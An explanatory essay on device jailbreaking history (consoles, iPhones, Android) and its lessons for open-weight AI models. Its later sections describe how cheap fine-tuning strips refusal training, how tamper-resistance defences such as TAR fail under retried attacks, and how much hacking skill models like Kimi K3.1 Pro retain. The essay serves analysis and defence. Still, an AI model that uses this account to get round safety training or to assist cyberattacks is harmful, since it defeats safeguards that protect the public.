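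Nintendo has apparently also banned innocent people by mistake. From 5 September 2026, many owners who denied any piracy reported the same error message, including one who had bought a new console from a large Japanese retailer two days earlier. A support agent blamed illegal software. By 7 September, several owners said their consoles were working online again and that customer support had blamed a server error for the bans, according to Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games*.

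Nintendo's US terms allow for more than a ban. In May 2025 Game File noticed a new clause under which Nintendo may make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if its owner breaks the rules. Hitmarker pointed out that the British terms warn only that a digital product, such as a game, may stop working. Nintendo's licence for the original Switch already warned that an unauthorised modification might leave a console unusable after an update. That warning, much like Apple's to iPhone owners in 2007, describes a risk the owner takes, whereas the new US clause allows Nintendo to disable a console deliberately.

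Nintendo does not seem to have used that right in full. The banned Switch 2 consoles still started and played games offline, although headlines called them "bricks", a word for devices that no longer work at all.

A server can deny service to an altered device but cannot stop it from running. This is enough for a bank, because the money is in the bank's own records and a customer with a rooted phone cannot move it without the bank's server. A game on a cartridge or a file already on the device needs no server. Makers can gain more control by keeping more of a product on their own servers, as Nintendo does with game-key cards, but a downloaded game can remain playable after a ban.

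Nintendo would have to send a console an instruction to disable it outright, either in an update or when the console next contacted its servers. A console that stays offline would never receive the instruction.

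## How long locks lasted, how many people broke them, and why

Remote checks and bans matter only if some owners alter their devices. Hobbyists have kept fairly good records of when owners could first alter each device, but estimates of how many did are much rougher.

### What counts as broken

Years can pass between a demonstration and a tool that ordinary owners can use. In December 2015, fail0verflow showed a PlayStation 4 running Linux (*Console Hacking 2015*). By 2019, hobbyists had released jailbreaks that played copied games on older PlayStation 4 software. Chen counted the PlayStation 4 that year among the consoles that nobody had cracked for piracy or cheating, but this was true at best of consoles with current software.

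Published figures for how long locks lasted also mix different kinds of break. Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) lists the Wii as broken after one month, but hackers first showed an unsigned program running on it 13 months after launch. The shorter figure probably refers to early tricks with the disc drive or the console's GameCube mode. For the Xbox 360, Steil gives 12 months until outsiders could run their own programs, but readers objected that people were playing copied games earlier in 2006, after altering the disc drive's firmware.

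In the table below, a lock counts as broken once outsiders have publicly run unapproved programs with control of the kernel or something more powerful. A working tool or a demonstration to other specialists is enough, but a screenshot or an announcement is not.

The Xbox One runs apps and games under separate kernels. In 2024 a hacker known as carrot_c4k3 released an exploit for the app side of the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. The table leaves it out because it did not reach the games or the hypervisor and because Microsoft fixed it.

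| Device | On sale | First public break | Kind of break | Could software repair it? | Hardware that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | Early 2002 (4 months) | Secret key read off the circuit board | No | None |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Late 2006 (12 months) | Hypervisor flaw; reset glitch in 2011 | Flaw yes, glitch mostly no | None |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | Dec 2007 (13 months) | Faulty signature check | Yes, except in an early bootloader | Later consoles, from the bootloader flaw only |
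| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Aug 2010 (3 years 9 months) | Kernel flaw; signing key months later | Flaw yes, key only partly | Later models, from the key leak only |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Dec 2015 (2 years 1 month) | Kernel flaw | Yes | None known |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 (12 years 4 months) | Two power faults | No | Xbox One S and X |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Dec 2017 (9 months) | Kernel flaws; boot ROM flaw in April 2018 | Kernel yes, boot ROM no | Consoles from mid-2018, until modchips in 2020 |
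| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2022 (1 year 11 months) | Kernel flaw | Yes | None known |
| Xbox Series X and S | Nov 2020 | None known | Does not apply | Does not apply | All |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Oct 2026 (1 year 4 months) | Flaws in a game and the system | Yes | No known break of the boot chain |
| First iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 (3 weeks) | No signature check on programs | Yes | None |
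| iPhone 4 | June 2010 | Aug 2010 (6 weeks) | Malicious web page; boot ROM flaw in October | Web page yes, boot ROM no | iPhone 4S onward, from that boot ROM flaw |
| iPhone 5 | Sept 2012 | Feb 2013 (5 months) | Software flaws; boot ROM flaw in 2019 | Software yes, boot ROM no | iPhone XS onward, from that boot ROM flaw |
| iPhone 11 | Sept 2019 | Feb 2020 (5 months) | Kernel flaw; boot ROM flaw in 2026 | Kernel yes, boot ROM no | iPhone 12 onward, from that boot ROM flaw |
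| iPhone 12 | Oct 2020 | Feb 2021 (4 months) | Kernel flaw | Yes | No known boot ROM flaw |
| iPhone 15 Pro | Sept 2023 | Aug 2026 (2 years 11 months) | Kernel flaw | Yes | No known boot ROM flaw |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 (1 month), demonstration only | Malicious PDF | Mostly | No known boot ROM flaw |

Steil thought in 2010 that devices were being broken faster, probably because more people were trying. That trend soon reversed for consoles. Of the consoles in the table released since 2013, only the original Switch was broken within a year. The wait for a public iPhone jailbreak tool grew from weeks to almost three years. Calif's attack on the iPhone 18 Pro took only a month, but Calif has not released it.

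The Switch 2 shows how little a first break can give owners. On 22 October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid released a jailbreak called ns2jb, made with help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, according to Doolan's *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (2026). It starts from a flaw in SmileBASIC 4, a programming app that Nintendo then removed from its shop. Owners can run their own programs and alter games until they turn the console off. The jailbreak includes no altered system software, and the saved games it copies stay encrypted (Gaming Reinvented, *ns2jb Switch 2 Jailbreak Released*, 2026).

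Nintendo fixed the system flaw on 10 November, 19 days after the release. Owners can still exploit a few games, but the code they run this way can no longer get out of the game. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the Switch 2's start-up checks, although the headline of Harper (2026), *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*, could suggest an earlier jailbreak with a modchip.

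### How many owners used the breaks

The best count of jailbroken iPhones comes from Cydia, Jay Freeman's store, which ran only on jailbroken devices. Freeman could therefore count these devices as they contacted the store. In early 2013, six weeks after the release of the evasi0n jailbreak, he had counted 18.2 million devices running iOS 6, about 13.8 million of them iPhones, according to iClarified's *18 Million Devices Were Jailbroken Before Apple Blocked Evasi0n With iOS 6.1.3* (2013).

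The Next Web's *Popular jailbreak software Cydia hits 14m monthly users on iOS 6* (2013) reported that Cydia had 23 million monthly users across all iOS versions. Business Insider's *The Latest Jailbreak Statistics Are Jaw-Dropping* compared this with the 500 million iOS devices Apple had sold, which gives 4.6%. The share among devices still in use was probably higher, because many of the 500 million were no longer used.

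Later figures are much lower. The security company Skycure found jailbreaks on 0.56% of iOS devices in 2016, according to SANS's *Twelve Word Tuesday* (2017). Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) puts the share at 0.04% among the phones its customers protect.

Jailbreaking surely became much rarer over these 12 years, since public tools can jailbreak few recent iPhones. But the decline was probably smaller than the more than hundredfold drop in these numbers, because Zimperium's customers are companies, whose employees have good reason not to jailbreak their work phones, and because some jailbreaks hide themselves from security software.

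Rooting on Android seems to have declined too. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that, as of 2017, Google had detected rooting on 5.6% of active devices, including those rooted by malware. Zimperium found that one in 400 devices (0.25%) was rooted. The company sells software that detects rooted phones, so it had no commercial reason to make them look rare.

Zimperium attributes the decline to phone makers tightening security and adding many of the customisation options that people used to root their phones to get. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, similarly asks who still needs to jailbreak an iPhone now that EU rules have partly opened it. Since 2024, Apple has had to allow other companies' app stores in the EU.

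Most owners leave a device alone even when its lock is permanently broken. The Wii's bootloader had a permanent flaw, but the Homebrew Channel, the usual program for starting unofficial software, had only a million users by late 2010, according to bushing and colleagues. That was 1.4% of the 73 million Wiis sold. The share of altered consoles was higher, because the count excludes people who only played copied games using a modchip in the disc drive.

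A demonstrated attack can work on many more devices than people will ever use it to alter. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes how an ordinary Android app can gain full control of a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra with a locked bootloader. The same approach works on Samsung's other flagships back to the Galaxy S23, and on many Xiaomi, Oppo, OnePlus and Realme phones. Nearly all of those phones presumably still run the software their makers installed.

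### Did Sony provoke its own hackers?

The PlayStation 3 originally had an option called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. The hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, but hobbyists could write and run whatever they liked. In September 2009 Sony launched a slimmer model without OtherOS. An update in April 2010 removed it from older consoles too, and owners who refused the update lost access to online services.

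Hotz attacked the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010. In August a company started selling PSJailbreak, a USB device that allowed both homemade programs and copied games, and in December fail0verflow presented its attack on Sony's signing key. In that talk, bushing and colleagues argued that the console had lasted 12 months, counting from the loss of Linux, rather than four years. They also showed a table of earlier devices. By their account, hobbyists had broken most of them to run Linux or their own programs, and piracy followed as a side effect.

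Steil, who had presented the original table in 2007, went further, concluding that the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

The hackers' own account supports this. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that fail0verflow gave the loss of Linux as its reason. The group had the skill to try earlier, since its members had broken the Wii within about a year of its launch. The PlayStation 3's signatures also contained one of the worst mistakes in the history of consoles, so good design doesn't explain why it lasted so long.

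The argument has two problems. OtherOS also helped attackers, because Hotz started the January attack from Linux on the console. The first complete jailbreak came from a company whose customers mostly wanted free games, and Steil accepted that piracy seemed to be a key motive in that case. Some readers doubted that anyone could have developed PSJailbreak in the four months after the April update, though work could have begun when the slim model appeared. Sony had also sold a Linux kit for the PlayStation 2, but modchips for playing copied games were still popular on that console.

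Allowing Linux probably kept some very capable hobbyists from attacking the console, but it gave pirates no reason to stop. Losing the hobbyists' goodwill hurt Sony because the hobbyists published what they found, and others could then use it for piracy.

### Making piracy a bad bargain

Microsoft planned the Xbox One's defences around what a pirate would be willing to spend. Suppose that altering one console costs *c*, a game costs *g*, and the owner would otherwise buy *n* games. Piracy saves the owner money only if

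*c* < *n* × *g*

Chen's team aimed to make altering a console cost $600, the price of ten games. At that price, someone who buys eight games over the life of the console would lose money by altering it.

A maker can also reduce what an owner gains by breaking a lock. The abstract of Gaasedelen's talk at RE//verse describes Xbox One software in which each layer depends on keys that change over time, so breaking one version does not let anyone decrypt or run later updates and games. A pirate who broke the kernel this year might have to break it again to play next year's games. Only the boot ROM lacked this protection.

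The hard part for the maker is that somebody has to discover an attack only once. If the research costs *F*, *N* people share that cost, and the parts and labour for each console cost *m*, then

*c* = *F* / *N* + *m*

Suppose the research costs $500,000 and each installation costs $50 (*m*). The price per console is $550 with 1,000 customers and $50.50 with a million. The maker of a popular console therefore has to keep *m* high by making owners do difficult physical work on every unit. A published key or a free software exploit brings *m* close to zero.

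Gaasedelen's public talk spared everyone else most of the research. Since the parts are cheap, the 2013 model probably no longer meets Microsoft's $600 target for an owner who can solder. Pure Xbox still expected few owners to try such a difficult modification. Microsoft had stopped making the console years earlier, after selling most of the games it would ever sell for it, so the attack came too late to hurt its business much.

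Microsoft also gave hobbyists a legal alternative. Since 2016, anyone who registers as a developer has been able to put an Xbox One into developer mode and run their own programs, separately from retail games. A Microsoft developer reportedly said this was deliberately meant to discourage hacking. Developer mode fits Steil's theory well, but it does not explain why nobody broke the console in the nearly three years before the mode existed.

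### Good engineering or lack of interest

Microsoft's consoles lasted four months, then 12 months, then more than 12 years, and each was much better designed than the one before. The PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month as the Xbox One and also had an AMD processor, but it had no hypervisor, and a kernel flaw was enough to break it after two years. Steil saw the same pattern in older devices, where better protection usually took longer to break.

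Steil also noticed that Nintendo's GameCube was an exception. It had weak protection but lasted a year, because hackers were more interested in the original Xbox, a more powerful machine that came out at the same time.

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) applies this explanation to the Xbox One. It praises the engineering but argues that Microsoft's best defence was that hardly anyone cared enough about the console to spend months attacking it. Most of its games were also available on PC, where people could copy and modify them more easily. By most estimates, the PlayStation 4 sold about twice as many units and had more exclusive games.

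Lifetimes alone cannot settle this. If an attack takes *W* hours of skilled work and hackers together spend *E* hours a year on it, the lock lasts roughly

*T* = *W* / *E*

An attack that requires 4,000 hours of work would take one person four years at 1,000 hours a year. Twenty people working at the same rate and dividing the work perfectly would need about ten weeks. A lock that lasts four years could therefore be very strong, or it could be fairly weak but have only one person trying to break it.

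The details of the attack are more informative. The Xbox One's boot ROM had no known programming mistake, so Gaasedelen had to combine two rare faults to break it. This is good evidence of the ROM's quality, regardless of how many people were trying to break it. Fail0verflow needed only two signatures to spot Sony's mistake on the PlayStation 3.

Some people did want to break into the Xbox One, because its reputation attracted those hoping to do something supposedly impossible. From the evidence, I think engineering kept casual attackers out and weak demand made the lock last some years longer, though nobody can say how many.

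### What the public record misses

Each date in the table is the latest the first break could have happened, because people may have kept earlier exploits private. For example, spies had already used some of the flaws behind the iPhone 15 Pro's first public jailbreak.

A device that nobody attacks looks the same as one that nobody can break, so the security of obscure products is hard to judge. The same is true of parts of popular products. For example, an owner who can run copied games by exploiting a kernel flaw has little reason to attack the boot ROM.

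People have had less time to break newer devices. The Xbox Series consoles have lasted six years without a known break of their games or start-up checks, but the Xbox One had also lasted six years when Chen gave the 2019 talk. Hobbyists sometimes return to old machines. In 2025, more than 19 years after the Xbox 360 went on sale, one published a new exploit for its hypervisor.

### What the law changed

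In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even on a device the person owns. It also bans making or selling tools to bypass such locks. A first offence committed deliberately for profit can bring up to five years in prison. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing locks, but not from the ban on tools.

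These exemptions have been broader for phones than for consoles. One from 2006 let owners unlock a phone to use it on another network, as Hotz did with the first iPhone. In July 2010, over Apple's objections, the Librarian also allowed people to jailbreak phones to run lawfully obtained programs. Later rounds renewed this permission and extended it to tablets. Console owners asked for the same permission in 2012, but the Librarian refused, largely because of piracy. Since then, the Librarian has granted console owners only narrow exceptions, such as one for repairing disc drives.

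The law did not determine how common jailbreaks were. iPhone jailbreaks almost disappeared while they were legal, and people continued to publish exploits for PlayStations, which the exemption does not cover. The exemption protects an owner from a lawsuit, but it does not require Apple to make jailbreaking possible.

Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in January 2011, days after Hotz published the PlayStation 3's root key. A federal court in California ordered Hotz to stop distributing it. Hotz settled that April, admitting no wrongdoing but accepting a permanent ban on further work against Sony's products. No court decided whether publishing the key was lawful. By the time of the settlement, copies of the key were all over the internet, and the consoles Sony had sold still accepted software signed with it.

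The lawsuit may have made other people more careful. When fail0verflow demonstrated Linux on the PlayStation 4, it released its Linux code but left users to find their own exploit. That made the work much less useful to pirates, although the group may have had other reasons for withholding the exploit.

Gary Bowser, a Canadian who promoted and helped sell Team Xecuter's modchips for the Switch, received the harshest punishment. He pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a US court sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a separate civil case, far more than he is ever likely to earn. The other two people charged in the criminal case do not appear to have stood trial in the United States.

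The prosecution broke up Team Xecuter's business, but Switch owners could soon buy copies of its modchips or build their own with free software. Authorities can arrest a company's staff and seize its stock and bank accounts, but that doesn't remove a design that thousands of people have downloaded.

In *How Hardware Hacking Constitutes Grey Markets*, Schaefer criticizes how console makers brought the authorities into this trade. Schaefer argues that the companies presented modchips purely as piracy and exaggerated the danger by linking sales to money laundering and even terrorism. Schaefer instead blames the companies' business model and credits console hackers with real innovation. That may be fair to the hobbyists, but Team Xecuter's products were plainly designed to sell to people who wanted copied games.

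Hajhamid released the Switch 2 jailbreak under a real name, four and a half years after Bowser's sentence. Nintendo's only visible response so far has been to withdraw SmileBASIC 4 and fix the flaw.

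## AI models whose weights anyone can copy

Someone who downloads an altered AI model only has to run it, without the soldering a Switch owner must do to install a modchip made from a free downloaded design.

Verified boot controls what a single device will run, using a check inside the chip that the owner cannot remove. An open-weight model is a file of numbers, called weights, that its developer has published for download. The file cannot perform a check, because a separate program reads the numbers and does the arithmetic. Anyone can write such a program or download a free one and run it on any computer with enough memory, so a person who has the weights can run the model without bypassing any check.

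Even very large models are easy to copy. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. They fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in about three hours and 20 minutes.

A developer can sign its weights just as Apple signs iOS. The signature helps people who want the original model, because others can hide harmful behaviour in a copy and pass it off as the original. But an iPhone stops booting when a check fails, whereas anyone who downloads weights can skip the check, and a fine-tuned copy runs just as well without a valid signature.

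Publishing a model's weights therefore means giving up all three requirements of a freeze. Confinement ends with the first download, and so do approval and withdrawal, because the developer doesn't control the computers that run the copies. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that once a model's files have spread, its developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than with a model on its own servers. A developer could instead encrypt the weights for particular chips, but then they would no longer be open.

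Developers can still set legal conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn over $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms work on companies with revenue and a reputation to lose, but they do little to restrain an anonymous user with a copy.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, along with everything else it has learned, so further training can weaken it.

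Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps. In each step, a program gives the model some examples, measures the error *L* between the model's answers and the desired ones, and adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce that error:

*θ*ₙₑw = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here ∇*L*(*θ*) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The arithmetic is the same whether the examples teach a model Swahili or to stop refusing requests.

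*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which very little fine-tuning, at trivial cost, undid a model's safety training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that fine-tuning on harmless material can sometimes weaken safeguards too, even when no one intends it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because the same experiment worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. The argument is fair but limited, because OpenAI could inspect those customers' training examples, watch how they used the altered model and delete it. Customers can disguise harmful examples to get past such screening, but the developer of an open model cannot screen at all.

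### The argument from jailbreaking

The history of phones and consoles suggests an argument about AI models with three premises:

1. Owners can alter what they hold.
2. Some of them will want to.
3. One owner can share an altered copy with everybody.

If all three are true, anyone who wants an altered version will be able to get one, whatever the developer does.

The first premise is true of phones and consoles only if somebody finds a flaw. Nobody is known to have broken the start-up checks or games of the Xbox Series consoles. The premise is true of open-weight models by design, because the developer hands over everything an owner needs.

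The main obstacle to altering a model is money. Someone can fine-tune a small model on a single graphics card, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. It saves computing time by using only 104 billion of them, about 4%, for each piece of text, but the computer still needs quick access to the rest. Holding the weights alone takes eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model, although some methods reduce the extra memory needed by training only a small set of added weights.

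These costs exclude most individuals, but companies, universities, governments and criminals with money can rent the chips by the hour. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular describes running its own copy of K3 to test the model's hacking skills.

As for the second premise, few people jailbreak their phones today, and probably only a small share of people who use open models want to remove the safeguards. But if the third premise is true, this should not reassure a developer much, because one capable person is enough to defeat the safeguards.

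Many more people alter models for ordinary reasons, such as adapting them to another language or a company's documents, or compressing them to fit a smaller computer. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family and posted them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most are presumably harmless, and Alibaba advertised the number as a success. Developers of open models usually invite such changes, whereas console makers fought people who altered their products. But if Alibaba wanted to freeze its models, more than 100,000 versions it had never approved would already be in circulation.

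AI models differ most from phones on the third premise. A hobbyist can publish an exploit, but each owner then has to use it on their own device, and it may work only on certain devices and software versions. Microsoft protected the Xbox One largely by making the work on each console expensive. Once one person has altered an AI model, everyone else only has to download the result and needs no skill in fine-tuning. If the alteration costs $10,000 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $10 per person.

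An altered copy costs no more to run than the original, but running the largest models is expensive enough to limit who can use them at home. Other people would have to pay a company to run the copy for them. A company has an address and a bank account, so a government can shut it down, as US prosecutors did with Team Xecuter. Authorities therefore have some control over the largest altered models, but much less over models that run on a laptop, and small models keep getting better.

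A phone maker can also repair a flaw so that the jailbreak fails on updated phones. A developer can't force an update onto an altered copy of a model, which keeps working for as long as someone keeps the file. The copy becomes outdated as newer models appear, but this is weak protection. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

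So the argument is stronger for open models than for the phones and consoles that inspired it. How much harm an altered model can do still depends on what the model knows and how well it can use that knowledge. Since developers cannot stop people from changing the weights, researchers have tried to make models hard to change in dangerous ways.

### Training a model to resist training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attackers. Their method, called TAR, starts by scrambling how the model processes text about a dangerous subject. It then runs several hundred rounds of further training. In each round, a program tries out several short fine-tuning attacks meant to bring back the forbidden knowledge. It measures how well they worked and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would work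 less well. In simplified form, the method looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*a* · average of *R*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* · *D*(*θ*)

where *R* measures how much the attack recovers, *D* measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities, and *a* and *b* set the balance between them.

The choice of *R* mattered a great deal. An earlier approach rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's error. The model learned to make that error very large for the first few steps, and then the attacker recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for staying as uncertain as possible about its answers throughout the attack.

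Tests of the method used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects. Each question had four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 different attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before fine-tuning | TAR, after fine-tuning | Best other method, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
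| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The protection lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was also much less effective for refusals than for knowledge. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

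An average over many attacks also overstates the protection, because an owner needs only one attack that works. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated some of the tests on the protected model that Tamirisa's team had released (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). Small changes to the tests, or just running them again, brought the biosecurity score back above 60%. Another team's defence failed in much the same way.

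Retrying helps attackers here, as it helped people glitching consoles. An attack that works 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

Someone fine-tuning a model has an advantage over someone soldering a console, because a failed attempt can ruin the console but ruins only one copy of the model file.

The protected model had also lost more ability than the first tests showed. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

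Qi and colleagues argued that researchers should say exactly which attacks such defences withstand, not that the defences are worthless. Makers of safes do this. One common rating certifies that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with ordinary burglary tools. Models are harder to rate this way because an owner can change the weights in countless ways, and testers can try only a few.

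In 2026, Hossain and colleagues published TamperBench, an attempt at a standard test. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, including five with special defences such as TAR. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the most effective settings, but counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. Without that limit, some models agreed to harmful requests but had lost much of their ability to help with them.

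All 21 models failed against at least one kind of tampering. In its worst case, each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues add that inventors of defences often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

One likely reason is that these methods conceal what a model knows without removing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes this about "unlearning", the general name for methods that try to delete knowledge after training. It mentions research into mathematical guarantees for AI models as a promising alternative, but nobody has yet shown that such guarantees work on models as large as today's best.

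### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A console owner can unlock a feature that the maker disabled but not one that the maker never built. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to AI by removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data.

The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list, and most documents passed. Those with at least two of the terms went to a small AI model, which checked whether the content was a concern. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

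The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered ones. It then tried to teach them the missing biology, using up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated one of the best added safeguards.

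This is the most encouraging result so far, but it has several limits. First, a model can use information it has never learned if someone supplies it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team notes that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

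Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness or obedience from almost any text. If so, a developer cannot use a filter to make a model refuse permanently.

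Resistance to 10,000 steps also adds little to the cost of an attack. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and the essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that this cost roughly $200. Good training data may be a greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of biology papers, which together with related datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to produce. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts. Once someone has done so, other people can copy the finished model for free.

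Finally, the tested models were small and not very capable. The essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute on a larger model, but a larger model might need fewer steps to learn the same material.

Filtering is only a partial substitute for a freeze. It makes one kind of alteration harder, but the owner can still alter the model in any other way, and the developer still cannot withdraw it.

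### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot used a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model hundreds of times larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3. The company had reason to worry about the model's hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes had tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, so an attacker did not need to alter the model.

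Moonshot noticed that its new model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, although the company hadn't set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

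To measure the effect, the company compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's normal defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
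|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. It kept about 48 of the 57 percentage points that the new training would have added without the cuts.

The effect was probably small because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A filter can remove facts about a particular virus without harming a model's other abilities, but a model that can find and fix mistakes in a large program already has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. Moonshot also started from K3, which already had some ability to exploit flaws, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning.

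The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot released it, so it doesn't show how much of the lost skill fine-tuning could restore. Few developers publish tests of what fine-tuning can restore. As of August 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss seemed to be the only leading open model whose developer had reported trying hostile fine-tuning before release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

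Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it did not promise that its model is harmless. It said K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been available for at least three months, and argued that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years.

By that standard the release is defensible. DeepSeek's open model already scored higher at attacking software, so deeper cuts to Kimi would have made little difference to what attackers could obtain. But the standard is relative, so it allows open models to become more dangerous as closed ones improve. People who want to misuse a model can also choose one from whichever developer was least careful.

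Moonshot AI had published the weights by early November, and anyone can now download them from the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. If the company later finds that it should have removed more, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall this one.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, postponed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to test its safety, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still retrain the model, restrict who uses it or decide not to release it.

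## Sealed AI models and chips that enforce rules

A developer can also let other people hold a model without publishing its weights, by sealing the weights inside a phone, an app or a server. The holder is then like a PlayStation owner, whose console contains Sony's decryption keys and is supposed to use them without revealing them.

### Models inside phones and apps

Apple and Google both install language models on phones. Apple's has about 3 billion weights and comes with the system software on recent iPhones. Google's, Gemini Nano, runs inside an Android component called AICore. An app can send either model a prompt and get text back, but the operating system does not let the app read the weights. This protects the weights from other app developers, but would not protect them from an owner who has taken over the kernel. Google has also shipped Gemini Nano with its Chrome browser for PCs,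 as a large file that the owner can copy from an ordinary folder.

Encrypting the file helps only while the model is idle. Most of a model's work consists of multiplications of the form

*y* = *Wx*

where *W* is a table of weights and *x* is a list of numbers that stands for the text so far. The processor needs the real values in *W*, so it has to decrypt them first, and from then on they are somewhere in the device in readable form. Mathematicians have found ways to compute with encrypted numbers directly, but these are so slow that designers turn to protected hardware instead, as *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains.

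Many app developers have left the AI models in their apps unencrypted. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. To tell which models were encrypted, they measured how random each file looked on a scale from 0 to 8. Ordinary model files usually scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones almost exactly 8. In 602 of those 1,468 apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could extract them from the installation file.

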